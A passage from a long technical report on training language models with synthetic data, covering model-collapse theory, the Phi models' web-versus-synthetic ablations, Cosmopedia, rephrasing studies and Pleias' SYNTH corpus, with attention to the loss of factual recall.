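| Latest output only, growing amount | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models. They pretrained chains of models with 9 to 125 million parameters, starting from TinyStories. Test loss rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment supports keeping the original corpus but doesn't show that the corpus has to be human-written.

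In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the synthetic answers differ systematically from the real ones. They found that even if only 1% of the data is synthetic, adding more data of both kinds eventually stops reducing the error.

With plentiful data, the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. At a share of 1%, the error is one ten-thousandth of what purely synthetic data would leave. At 40%, the share in phi-4's mixture, it would be 16%. If the synthetic answers are right on average, this error disappears.

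The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows from one model to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the data grows. A bounded average error also does not guarantee that rare content survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated pictures of faces, error rose only slowly, but the models seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses.

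*A Tale of Tails* predicts that, for rare facts, if a fixed share of the corpus is human text, error eventually starts falling again, but roughly as if the model were trained on the human documents alone. A model trained on a corpus that is 10% human would need about ten times as many documents as one trained only on human text to reach the same error.

### How a student can outdo its generator

phi-1 beat GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, although GPT-3.5 wrote its textbooks and exercises. The human code in phi-1's corpus may have helped, but there are also general reasons why a student can do better than its generator.

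Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let $X$ be the truth about some task, $Z_t$ the generator, $Z_{t+1}$ the student and $S$ an outside signal, such as the result of running code. Then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

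where $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. With no outside signal, the last term is zero, and the student can't have more information about the task than the generator had. Random sampling doesn't change this, but it does produce different attempts for a signal to choose among.

Suppose a generator solves a kind of programming problem 30% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, at least one will be right for 97% of the problems. A developer who runs the programs against good tests and keeps only those that pass can train the student almost entirely on correct solutions. The test results add information the generator lacked about which attempts were right.

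Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues measured this gap in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024). They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. The candidate the model rated most probable was within 1% of the correct answer for 19.2% of problems, while at least one of the 50 was that close for 60.4%.

Feng and colleagues' theory, which covers questions with two possible answers, predicts that a student with unlimited data learns to answer correctly even with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker keeps more right answers than wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then 66% of the accepted answers are right. But the theory depends on errors canceling out over many examples, which won't happen with a false date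 repeated in every document.

Seeds are another source of information. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter rephraser to improve web pages while staying faithful to them. Mixing its output with an equal amount of the original text improved a 2.8-billion-parameter student by 3.7% on average across 22 tests, compared with training on the original text alone. A student can benefit from a generator smaller than itself because the facts come from the pages.

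Majority voting is harder to explain, because the votes all come from the generator. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the data processing inequality does not account for how much computation the processing takes. The rules of chess determine the best moves, but the program AlphaZero had to play itself for thousands of processor-hours to find good ones. Similarly, a majority vote can be right more often than a single attempt, and a student trained on the majority answers could learn to give them in one attempt. Computation can derive what follows from the generator's knowledge, but it cannot supply facts that don't, such as the date of a festival the generator never read about.

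### Facts are harder to check

Developers can test a generated sorting program by running it, but they can't check a factual sentence such as "The festival began in 1874" that way. They can instead generate several answers and keep the most common one, check the sentence with another model, or compare it with a source. Keeping the most common answer won't correct a wrong date that the generator has learned.

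A model used to filter synthetic text can pass on its own mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated training on answers filtered by a biased checker. Filtering helped at first by removing random errors, but in the long run the trained model converged on the checker's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

The checker also has to stay fixed. Li, Sun and Deng had a model judge answers by standards it inferred for itself, and repeatedly trained it on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them after each round, until it rejected nearly all of them.

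No checker can restore a fact that the generator left out, and a poor one may remove others. If a checking model accepts 95% of familiar truths but only half of obscure ones, because it doesn't recognize them, it will remove half of the facts that were already scarce. Comparing text with a reliable source avoids this, but then the developer depends on human writing again, at least for facts.

### Predictions that experiments can test

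If generators underrepresent rare facts, a model trained on generated textbooks should trail a web-trained model of the same size most on questions about rarely mentioned facts, and much less on reasoning. An equal gap on common and rare facts would suggest some other cause. Rephrased web text should preserve more rare facts than generated textbooks do.

Adding more text from the same seeds should eventually stop improving recall of rare facts, while new seeds or more human text should improve it again. Counting how often a subject appears in a corpus won't be enough to detect the loss of rare facts about it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained a chain of image models on pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the images still counted as bags, but the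 most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A corpus could likewise keep its pages about a rare disease but lose the symptoms that distinguish it.

Student models should outperform their generators mainly in subjects where answers can be checked reliably, such as programming and mathematics. On facts that nobody compared with a source, a student's mistakes should often match those of the model that wrote or checked its corpus.

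## Controlled comparisons of synthetic and web text: reasoning and factual knowledge

The Phi models differ from one another in too many ways to show what synthetic text contributed. A better test is to train models of the same design on different corpora, as Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face have all done. Together, their results suggest that generated text can improve reasoning, but that a model trained on it alone recalls fewer facts. This loss appears to be much smaller with rephrased web text than with generated textbooks.

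### phi-1.5 and its web-trained counterparts

Li and colleagues trained two more models with phi-1.5's architecture and its 1.3 billion parameters. The first, phi-1.5-web-only, learned from 88 billion tokens of filtered web pages and 7 billion tokens of filtered code, with no synthetic text. The second, phi-1.5-web, learned from a mixture of about 40% filtered web text, 40% new synthetic text and 20% phi-1 data.

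| Test | Web only | phi-1.5 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |

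The difference is very large in math and almost zero on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag depends more on memorized knowledge than the other common-sense tests do.

The web-only model was a credible baseline. Li and colleagues trained it on only about 15% of the web collection, yet it outperformed Falcon-RW-1.3B, a model of the same size trained on the full collection.

The two corpora also differed in size, code content and purpose. phi-1.5's had 30 billion tokens and the web-only model's had 95 billion. phi-1.5 also trained on phi-1's generated Python textbooks and, it seems, its coding exercises, while the web-only model had neither. Since phi-1.5 solved the math problems by writing code, practice with short Python functions may account for part of its math score. Microsoft had the synthetic text written to teach common sense and general knowledge, but only filtered the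 web pages for quality. The experiment therefore tests the effect of targeting the text as much as the effect of generating it. Web text can also teach grade-school math to a large enough model, since Llama 65B solved 50.9% of the same problems.

Adding web text to the synthetic corpus seems to have helped most with math and code, and Li and colleagues credit the web data. But the improvement in code could have come from extra training on phi-1's coding data, and the web text may have added little. phi-1.5-web trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5. Both models processed 120 billion tokens of the new synthetic text, which made up 40 percent of phi-1.5-web's total. phi-1.5-web also processed 120 billion tokens of web text and about 60 billion tokens of phi-1's data, compared with 30 billion tokens of phi-1's data for phi-1.5.

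### phi-4: taking web text out and putting it back

Microsoft ran cleaner experiments for phi-4, including a test of factual recall. Starting from the second phase of the phi-3 training method, Abdin and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same number of tokens. One model in each pair made four passes through a fixed set of synthetic text and the other made twelve, with fresh web text making up the rest. The models that made twelve passes scored higher on MMLU, so repeating the synthetic text helped more than adding new web pages, at least on that test.

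The team then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes through each source, and a second one on equal shares of synthetic text and rephrased web text. The table shows how their scores differ from those of phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic text.

| Test | Synthetic only | Synthetic and rephrased web text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
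| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

The models improved at math and code but got much worse at TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that a model must answer without multiple-choice options. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic text made up more false statements.

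phi-3-medium is an imperfect control, because the new models' synthetic text included sources that it never had. Some of the gains in reasoning may therefore come from better synthetic text, and not from the removal of web text. The two 13-billion-parameter models are easier to compare with each other. Replacing half of the synthetic text with rephrased web pages recovered 7.1 of the 14.8 points lost on TriviaQA.

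To choose phi-4's data mixture, Microsoft trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. In every run, 25% of the tokens came from code and acquired sources such as books, and Microsoft varied how it divided the other 75%. Each figure below is relative to the mixture it chose.

| Test | Equal thirds of synthetic, web and rephrased | Synthetic only | Synthetic and rephrased | Synthetic and web |
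|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −3.3 | +3.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | +3.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| MATH | −5.4 | +4.0 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| GSM8K | −5.8 | +2.1 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| HumanEval | −1.2 | −6.1 | −1.2 | −4.3 |
| MBPP | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.6 | −2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.6 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA | +3.3 | −3.0 | −3.7 | +6.9 |
| Average | −2.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

Web text clearly helped only on TriviaQA, where the mixture of synthetic and web text beat the purely synthetic one by 9.9 points. The HumanEval figures are less reliable, because that benchmark has only 164 problems and a difference of 6.1 points is ten of them.

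Rephrased web text did not help recall in these runs, although it had halved the loss in the 13-billion-parameter models. Abdin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. One possible reason is that every 7-billion-parameter model also learned from books and papers, which may have supplied some of the same facts.

The mixture with the highest average score gave the whole 75% to synthetic text. Microsoft chose one that averaged 0.8 points lower because the team wanted to restore factual knowledge and balance the model's abilities. The team reports that the gap between this mixture and the synthetic-heavy ones largely closed after post-training.

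Phi-4's final training mixture, which was 30% original or rephrased web text, restored most of the lost factual recall but did not raise it above that of the previous model, phi-3-medium. After pretraining, phi-4 scored 8.9 points higher than phi-3-medium on MATH and 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, although phi-4 had trained on about twice as many tokens.

### What phi-4's score on SimpleQA means

The finished phi-4 also did badly on SimpleQA, which tests recall with short questions mostly about obscure facts, such as how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. It scored 3.0, compared with 7.6 for Phi-3's 14-billion-parameter model, 5.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and 39.4 for GPT-4o.

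Abdin and colleagues argue that good behavior gets a bad score. Before post-training to reduce invented answers, phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance. Asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible answer. The team had the model try each of a set of trivia questions several times, then trained it to answer those it usually got right and decline those it usually got wrong. They also used GPT-4o to make real questions unanswerable, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart with "Edgar Greenwood" in a question about when she crossed the Atlantic, and trained phi-4 to decline those too.

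The scoring rule makes it possible to check how much this explains. As OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes, a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Let $c$ be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and $a$ the share it attempts. The reported score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of $c$ and $c/a$, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts. This simplifies to

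$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that attempts every question and gets 6% right, for a score of 6. If it learns to decline 94% of the questions and gets 3% right and 3% wrong, its score falls to about 5.7, even though its wrong answers drop from 94% of the questions to 3%.

Since $a$ lies between 0 and 1, a score of 3.0 means that the finished phi-4 answered between 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly. The base model scored higher than Qwen's 5.4 and almost never declined to answer, so it must have answered more than about 5.4% correctly. Post-training therefore removed at least close to half of its correct answers, though Abdin and colleagues note that some would have been lucky guesses. Declining to answer does explain why phi-4 fell behind Qwen.

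But declining a question lowers this score only when the model would have answered it correctly. phi-4 declined too many such questions, and its score would have gone up if it had declined only the ones it would have gotten wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two later models on the same test. One declined 52% of the questions and answered 22% correctly, while the other declined 1% and answered 24% correctly. By the formula above, the first would score about 30 and the second about 24.

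Declining to answer also cannot explain the gap between phi-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o must have answered at least 24% of the questions correctly to score 39.4, while Abdin and colleagues estimate that small models manage only 5–10%. Qwen's low score suggests that much of this gap comes from size rather than synthetic text. phi-3-medium's score of 7.6 might hint that phi-4's corpus reduced its factual knowledge, but the two models also had different post-training. The TriviaQA experiments are much better evidence of such a reduction because they compared models that had not yet been trained to decline.

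### Generated textbooks and rephrased pages at small scale

Microsoft's experiments used its own unpublished text. Kang and colleagues tested the general approach on more than a thousand models, using text generated with prompts that they published. They compared ten corpora. One was unfiltered web text, and three were entirely synthetic, made up of encyclopedia-style rewriting, questions and answers, or generated textbooks. The other six were mixtures in which one of these kinds of synthetic text made up one third or two thirds of the total.

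They measured loss on human text that the models had not trained on, taken from 14 sources that included medical papers, court records, film subtitles and novels, and from a set of Wikipedia articles. For each corpus they then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, while $E$ is the loss remaining with an infinitely large model and infinite data. A version with only the data term, fitted on runs of billion-parameter models with up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss of models that size at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%.

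Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web text, and models trained on a corpus that was two-thirds textbooks also did worse. With one third textbooks, however, a billion-parameter model overtook its web-trained equivalent after about 20 billion tokens. This advantage appeared to be smaller for larger models.

Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary web text, but mixtures of the two were much better. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. A speedup this large doesn't require a large difference in loss, because loss falls more slowly as data accumulates. If $\beta$ were 0.3, reducing the data term by 40% would take about five and a half times as much data.

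In a separate search over about 400 smaller runs, the best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smallest runs and rose with scale. Kang and colleagues list 20% and 50% among the shares they tried in this search, but none in between, so 30% is presumably an interpolation.

These results don't settle whether Microsoft's textbooks were a good idea, because Kang and colleagues' generator had only 7 billion parameters and their method was much simpler than the ones Microsoft used for phi-4. They also compared generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only for rephrasing. The 8-billion one beat the smallest, and the largest gave no further benefit. A better generator could matter much more for textbooks, which take most of their facts from the generator.

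The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the web text was unfiltered, which made it a weaker baseline than the filtered text most developers use. The extrapolations also need caution, because the fitted values of $E$ imply that training on synthetic textbooks alone would eventually do better than training on web text, although it did clearly worse in the actual runs.

### Which kind of rewriting works

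Niklaus and colleagues kept the source pages the same and varied the instructions to the generator. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten pages and half filtered web pages, then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the filtered pages alone gave an average of 11.82, compared with 13.77 for DCLM, the best web corpus they tried.

Turning pages into math problems with worked solutions gave a score of 15.31. Tables followed by a question gave 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions 14.45, and tutorials 14.30. Plainer rewrites scored lower, with 13.14 for an encyclopedia style and 13.01 for summaries. Both beat the source pages but not DCLM. An existing prompt that restructures a page's facts into textbook-like passages gave 11.81, no improvement over the source pages.

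The gains are too large to be chance. Adding text in table form improved the average score by about 5 points, while scores varied by less than half a point across runs with different random starting points. But Niklaus and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can rise because a model is familiar with the format, as well as because its training text is better. Much of the improvement came on SQuAD, where a model reads a passage and answers questions about it, and several of the rewriting formats give practice at that kind of task.

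They also conclude that a generator needs only about a billion parameters. Their detailed scores for the math format support a more limited conclusion:

| Parameters of the generator | Average score | GSM8K | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

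The students' math scores rose with each increase in generator size. The billion-parameter generator has the best average because its students did so well on SQuAD. A developer who cares about math might still prefer the largest generator.

Another comparison shows that these averages depend little on whether the text is correct. Models trained on text from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, averaged 16.55 across the four new formats, while those trained on text from Alibaba's Qwen 3 averaged 14.49. Yet only 57.3% of the equations in SmolLM2's math problems were right, compared with 78.9% of Qwen 3's, and 23% of the texts SmolLM2 wrote as math problems contained no digits. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's success to the variety of its text. In 10,000 outputs, it used 1,897 different openings, while Qwen 3 used 40.

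Variety can't be the whole explanation. Falcon 3 had only 476 different openings, but its students came second, ahead of those trained on text from three generators with more than twice as many. The two groups of students also scored only 11.71 and 11.47 on GSM8K, so they were too weak at math to reveal much harm from the errors.

### Training on rewritten text alone

Niklaus and colleagues then took away the original pages and trained on rewritten text only.

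| Format | Average, rewritten only | Average, half original | TriviaQA, rewritten only | TriviaQA, half original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 | 14.26 | 14.50 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 | 12.00 | 15.45 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 | 11.11 | 13.46 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 | 12.03 | 14.42 |

Keeping some original text improved every average, though barely for math problems. All four formats scored lower on HellaSwag without the original pages.

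The TriviaQA scores are more relevant to factual knowledge. Models trained only on the source pages scored 11.62, while those trained only on rewritten versions scored between 11.11 and 14.26. Rewriting therefore preserved most of the knowledge this test measures, or made it easier for the models to use.

Training on generated textbooks reduced factual recall sharply. A model trained on Cosmopedia, the public corpus of generated textbooks and stories, scored 2.34 on TriviaQA, 83% lower than the 13.76 scored by a model trained on DCLM. Its scores on MMLU and ARC, which test academic subjects and school science, were only about a quarter lower. This pattern matches the theoretical prediction that rephrased text should keep more rare facts than textbooks. But the Cosmopedia model didn't show the improvement in reasoning that Microsoft found, scoring 10.78 in math to the DCLM model's 10.87. This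 may be because the model was so small and the training so short.

### Why recall suffers more than reasoning

A model can learn to set up an equation from thousands of different word problems, so it hardly matters if one is missing. But the result of the 1906 Bodmin by-election appears in few documents, and a model can't learn it from exercises about other elections.

*Why language models hallucinate* shows that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. A model is especially likely to get an isolated fact wrong if the fact appears only once, because it can't work the fact out from a pattern. Recurring patterns such as grammar don't cause this problem. A corpus of generated textbooks contains many such patterns and few isolated facts, so it should produce roughly the combination that Microsoft observed.

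Trained without web text, Microsoft's 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points on MMLU but lost 14.8 on TriviaQA. Both benchmarks are used to test knowledge, but the results differed because MMLU covers subjects that textbooks teach and offers four possible answers, so a model can eliminate some by reasoning. TriviaQA asks for names and titles and offers no options.

A model might also fail quiz questions because it learned the facts in a form it can't use to answer them. Niklaus and colleagues' results suggest that this is part of the problem. When they replaced half of Cosmopedia with tutorials rewritten from Cosmopedia itself, the TriviaQA score rose from 2.34 to 5.76. The rewriting drew on no new source pages, so either the new form helped or the small generator added facts of its own. When they used filtered web pages instead of the tutorials, the score reached 12.91, so missing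 content seems to matter more than form.

None of these studies sorted the quiz questions by how often each fact occurs on the web, which would test the theory more directly.

The lost recall is evidence that a model doesn't learn what its developers leave out, but it also shows that omission can be crude. Microsoft left out a kind of source, web pages, rather than particular facts, and lost quiz knowledge that it then wanted back. These experiments don't show whether a developer could remove a chosen subject and keep the rest.

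### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90% and got their best average scores between 60% and 80%. The two studies also rank the formats differently. Kang and colleagues projected the lowest eventual loss for a mixture with encyclopedia-style text, but in Niklaus and colleagues' benchmarks, question-and-answer text scored higher than encyclopedia-style text (14.58 versus 13.14).

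The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement, though it may not explain all of it, because the studies also used different prompts, generators and web pages. Loss on human text measures how well a model predicts everything people write, including layout. Kang and colleagues found that some of the highest losses came from items that were common in the test text but rare in some of the training corpora, such as double line breaks and Danish or Turkish words. A model can have a higher loss on these without being any worse at science questions. Benchmarks, by contrast, consist mostly of questions, so they favor a corpus full of questions and answers.

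Neither measure is good at detecting a loss of rare facts, such as names and dates. If one token in a thousand states such a fact, and a model's loss on those tokens rises by 2, each correct token becomes about seven times less probable, but the average loss rises by only 0.002. If the average loss were 3, the typical error in Kang and colleagues' predictions would be about 0.012, six times as large as that rise, so a model could lose many of these facts without any visible change in its scaling curve.

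An average of benchmark scores can also hide this loss of factual knowledge. In phi-4's mixture experiments, the model trained without web text had the highest average score, and Microsoft noticed the loss only because the eight benchmarks included TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

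## Open attempts to reproduce the results

Microsoft published neither its corpora nor the prompts used to generate them, so outsiders can test its method only by recreating it from the published description. Their results can suggest whether that description includes the important details or whether choices Microsoft didn't disclose made the difference. Several groups have tried to recreate the method, and the largest efforts came from Hugging Face and from Pleias, a startup in Paris.

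### Cosmopedia and Cosmo-1B

Hugging Face built Cosmopedia in early 2024 using Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The company reports that the corpus contains 30 million textbooks, blog posts and stories totaling 25 billion tokens, an average of a little over 800 tokens each. The seeds for the prompts included web pages that the team had grouped by topic, OpenStax textbooks, Khan Academy courses and WikiHow articles.

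According to Ecosyste.ms, the project's code includes two cleaning steps. One uses MinHash to find near-duplicate documents by comparing short fingerprints of them. The other looks for word sequences that also occur in benchmark questions. Hugging Face took this precaution against contamination before training models on the corpus.

The team then trained Cosmo-1B, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on a corpus much like phi-1.5's. Both had about 30 billion tokens, at least 80% of them synthetic. Hugging Face had not tried generating code, so it added human-written Python files and notebooks, along with some mathematical web text. It also included formatted conversations so that the model could chat without post-training.

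Hugging Face reported that Cosmo-1B beat TinyLlama 1.1B, a smaller model trained on web text and code, on school science questions and MMLU. Cosmo-1B roughly matched Qwen-1.5-1B on two science tests but trailed phi-1.5. It had about a third more parameters than phi-1.5 and processed more tokens in training (180 billion versus 150 billion), so neither size nor amount of training explains the gap. Hugging Face suspected that the synthetic text Microsoft used for phi-1.5 was better, perhaps because of the model that generated it, the choice of topics or the prompts, but did not test these explanations separately.

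One of Hugging Face's own sample outputs from Cosmo-1B contains an error that can be easy to miss in fluent textbook prose. Given the words "Photosynthesis is", the model wrote a correct definition, then described electrons passing through photosystem II "before being reduced to water". Plants do the reverse at that step, splitting water to obtain electrons.

### Hugging Face returns to web text

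For its next models, Hugging Face changed the textbooks and their share of the training data. The new textbooks, Cosmopedia v2, contained 28 billion tokens on more than 34,000 topics, according to Turing Post. About 40% was at middle-school level, to improve common sense and science knowledge, and 30% was at college level. Hugging Face trained the first SmolLM models on this text and roughly eight times as much filtered web text.

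The share fell much further in the next generation. According to a summary of *SmolLM2*, the generated textbooks appeared only in the last of four stages, where they made up 4% of about a trillion tokens. That is less than half a percent of the run's 11 trillion tokens. Limited supply may be part of the reason, since 28 billion tokens is a small amount for a run of that length. But Hugging Face could have generated more, and it knew better than anyone outside Microsoft what such text could do.

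Cosmopedia has also done poorly in comparisons with rephrased text. *BeyondWeb* reports that a corpus of rephrased web text outperformed Cosmopedia by up to 5.1 points on average across 14 benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the rephrased corpus beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Cosmopedia, with both trained for 180 billion tokens. Datology AI, which produced these results, has a commercial interest in them, but Cosmopedia also did badly in Niklaus and colleagues' tests.

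These results are stronger evidence against Cosmopedia than against generated textbooks in general. Kang and colleagues also got poor results from generated textbooks, but their generator was smaller than Mixtral. No open project has repeated phi-1.5's method with a generator and topic list that match Microsoft's.

*1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a 57-billion-token corpus of roughly 40% textbooks and literature, 40% web text and 20% code. It says this mix mimics phi-1.5, but the proportions are those of phi-1.5-web, the variant that Microsoft trained partly on web text. People wrote most of the "textbook" portion, which consists largely of scientific papers, Wikipedia and old books. Three sets of generated textbooks supply only 1.9% of the corpus, so the project provides little evidence about synthetic text.

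### SYNTH: exercises built from an encyclopedia

Pleias took a different approach with SYNTH, released in November 2025. In *Open Data Flows*, Langlais (2025), who works at Pleias, gives control as one of the motives. Langlais argues that developers can't filter problematic or poisoned content out of web archives at scale, and that companies using a web-trained model can't be sure its behavior fits their rules.

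Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025) describes a corpus built around Wikipedia's 50,000 "vital articles", which volunteers have chosen as the topics every encyclopedia should cover. Pleias added some recipes and several thousand articles on subjects such as law, medicine and chemistry. A later paper, *It's All Training* (2026), reports that Pleias used every section of the 10,000 most important vital articles, but only the opening summary of the other 40,000. It also reports that Pleias produced almost 80 billion tokens of exercises in eight languages from about 80 million tokens of source text.

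For the main set of exercises, a generator reads a passage and writes a question about it. Random settings determine the question's type, difficulty, language and style, and the kind of person asking. A second generator receives the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere in the collection. It writes a reasoning trace, which is a record of the steps leading to the answer, and then the answer. It writes as if it were recalling the facts instead of reading them. Other exercises cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied documents. For arithmetic, Pleias took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers and recomputed the solutions.

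The generators are small models that Pleias fine-tuned for these tasks. Prompting one large model with rotating instructions had produced too narrow a range of questions. Pleias trained the small models on about 81,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model that outsiders can't fully inspect, although they can read SYNTH and trace its seeds.

### What the SYNTH models can do

Pleias first trained two models on SYNTH alone, Baguettotron with 321 million parameters and Monad with 56 million. In November 2025, Pleias called Baguettotron the best in its class on MMLU, grade-school math and a test of answering questions from several documents. The model's page, Pleias' *Baguettotron*, makes a more modest claim, placing it close to a Qwen model about twice its size and well ahead of a similarly sized Gemma model from Google. According to Langlais, Baguettotron scored above chance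 on MMLU after fewer than 10 billion tokens.

Pleias later trained a 600-million-parameter version and one with 13 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. To test factual accuracy, Pleias asked models about 500 subjects from SYNTH's seed articles. Another model split each answer into claims and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia article. The table gives the number of claims the article supported, first as a share of those it supported or contradicted, then as a share of all claims.

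| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Supported, of checkable claims | Supported, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad | 56 million | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 2 trillion | 57.6% | 19.4% |
| Baguettotron | 321 million | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 4 trillion | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 594 million | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
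| Qwen3 | 600 million | about 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | about 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |

This is impressive for so little training, but Pleias chose the subjects from articles covered in its models' training. Its larger models scored an average of 4.7 points below the Qwen model on 22 multiple-choice tests, after training on less than 1/200 as many tokens. They did much worse on some tests where broad knowledge helps, including ARC-Challenge.

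A controlled comparison gives better evidence about the corpus itself. Pleias trained two more models with the same design as Baguettotron-600M and for the same number of steps, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither produced valid multiple-choice answers at first, so Pleias gave both a short round of post-training on conversations and exam questions.

| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
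|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| Wikipedia, then post-training | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs, then post-training | 25.1% | 13.5% |

The gap is large, but random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so the comparison models had barely learned anything these tests could measure. Neither comparison corpus was a broad, filtered web crawl, the alternative most developers would use. The model trained on SYNTH also saw questions and worked answers throughout training, while the others saw them only at the end. The result shows that training on exercises works better than training on encyclopedia articles at this scale, but not how much of the benefit comes from the exercise format and how much from skills that the generators passed on.

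The reasoning traces account for only a small part of the gap. When Pleias removed them and retrained the 600-million-parameter model, its multiple-choice average fell by 0.4 points and its open-ended average by 2.3. Most of the loss came from two tests, one on nuclear science and one on whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

### Asking about subjects that Pleias left out

In its most informative experiment, Pleias asked its largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not among SYNTH's seeds. It compared the answers with those of OLMoE, which has about as many active parameters but was trained mainly on web text.

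| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Accuracy of checkable claims when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model, subjects in the seeds | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH model, other subjects | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, subjects in the seeds | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE, other subjects | 7% | 81% |

This supports the omission claim, that a model doesn't learn what its developers leave out. In their attempted answers about the 600 other subjects, the SYNTH model made 960 claims that Wikipedia supported, and OLMoE made 10,581. But the omission was incomplete, because the names of 298 of the subjects occurred somewhere in SYNTH, although some were phrases too common to teach the model anything about the subject. Even for the 302 names that never occurred, the SYNTH model answered about a quarter of the time, and 55% of its checkable claims were right. It may have guessed some facts from the name alone, or drawn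 on related articles. A developer trying to keep a dangerous subject out of a model would have to consider both possibilities.

The same experiment is also relevant to the inclusion claim. Unlike phi-4, the SYNTH model often responded that it did not know, without any post-training. Pleias had designed a fifth of its main question set to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a corpus of confidently answered questions would teach a model always to answer. *It's All Training* attributes part of the models' accuracy to this choice. That is plausible, but Pleias did not train a model without those questions to check. One drawback is that the model also declined to answer about a fifth of the subjects it had been trained on.

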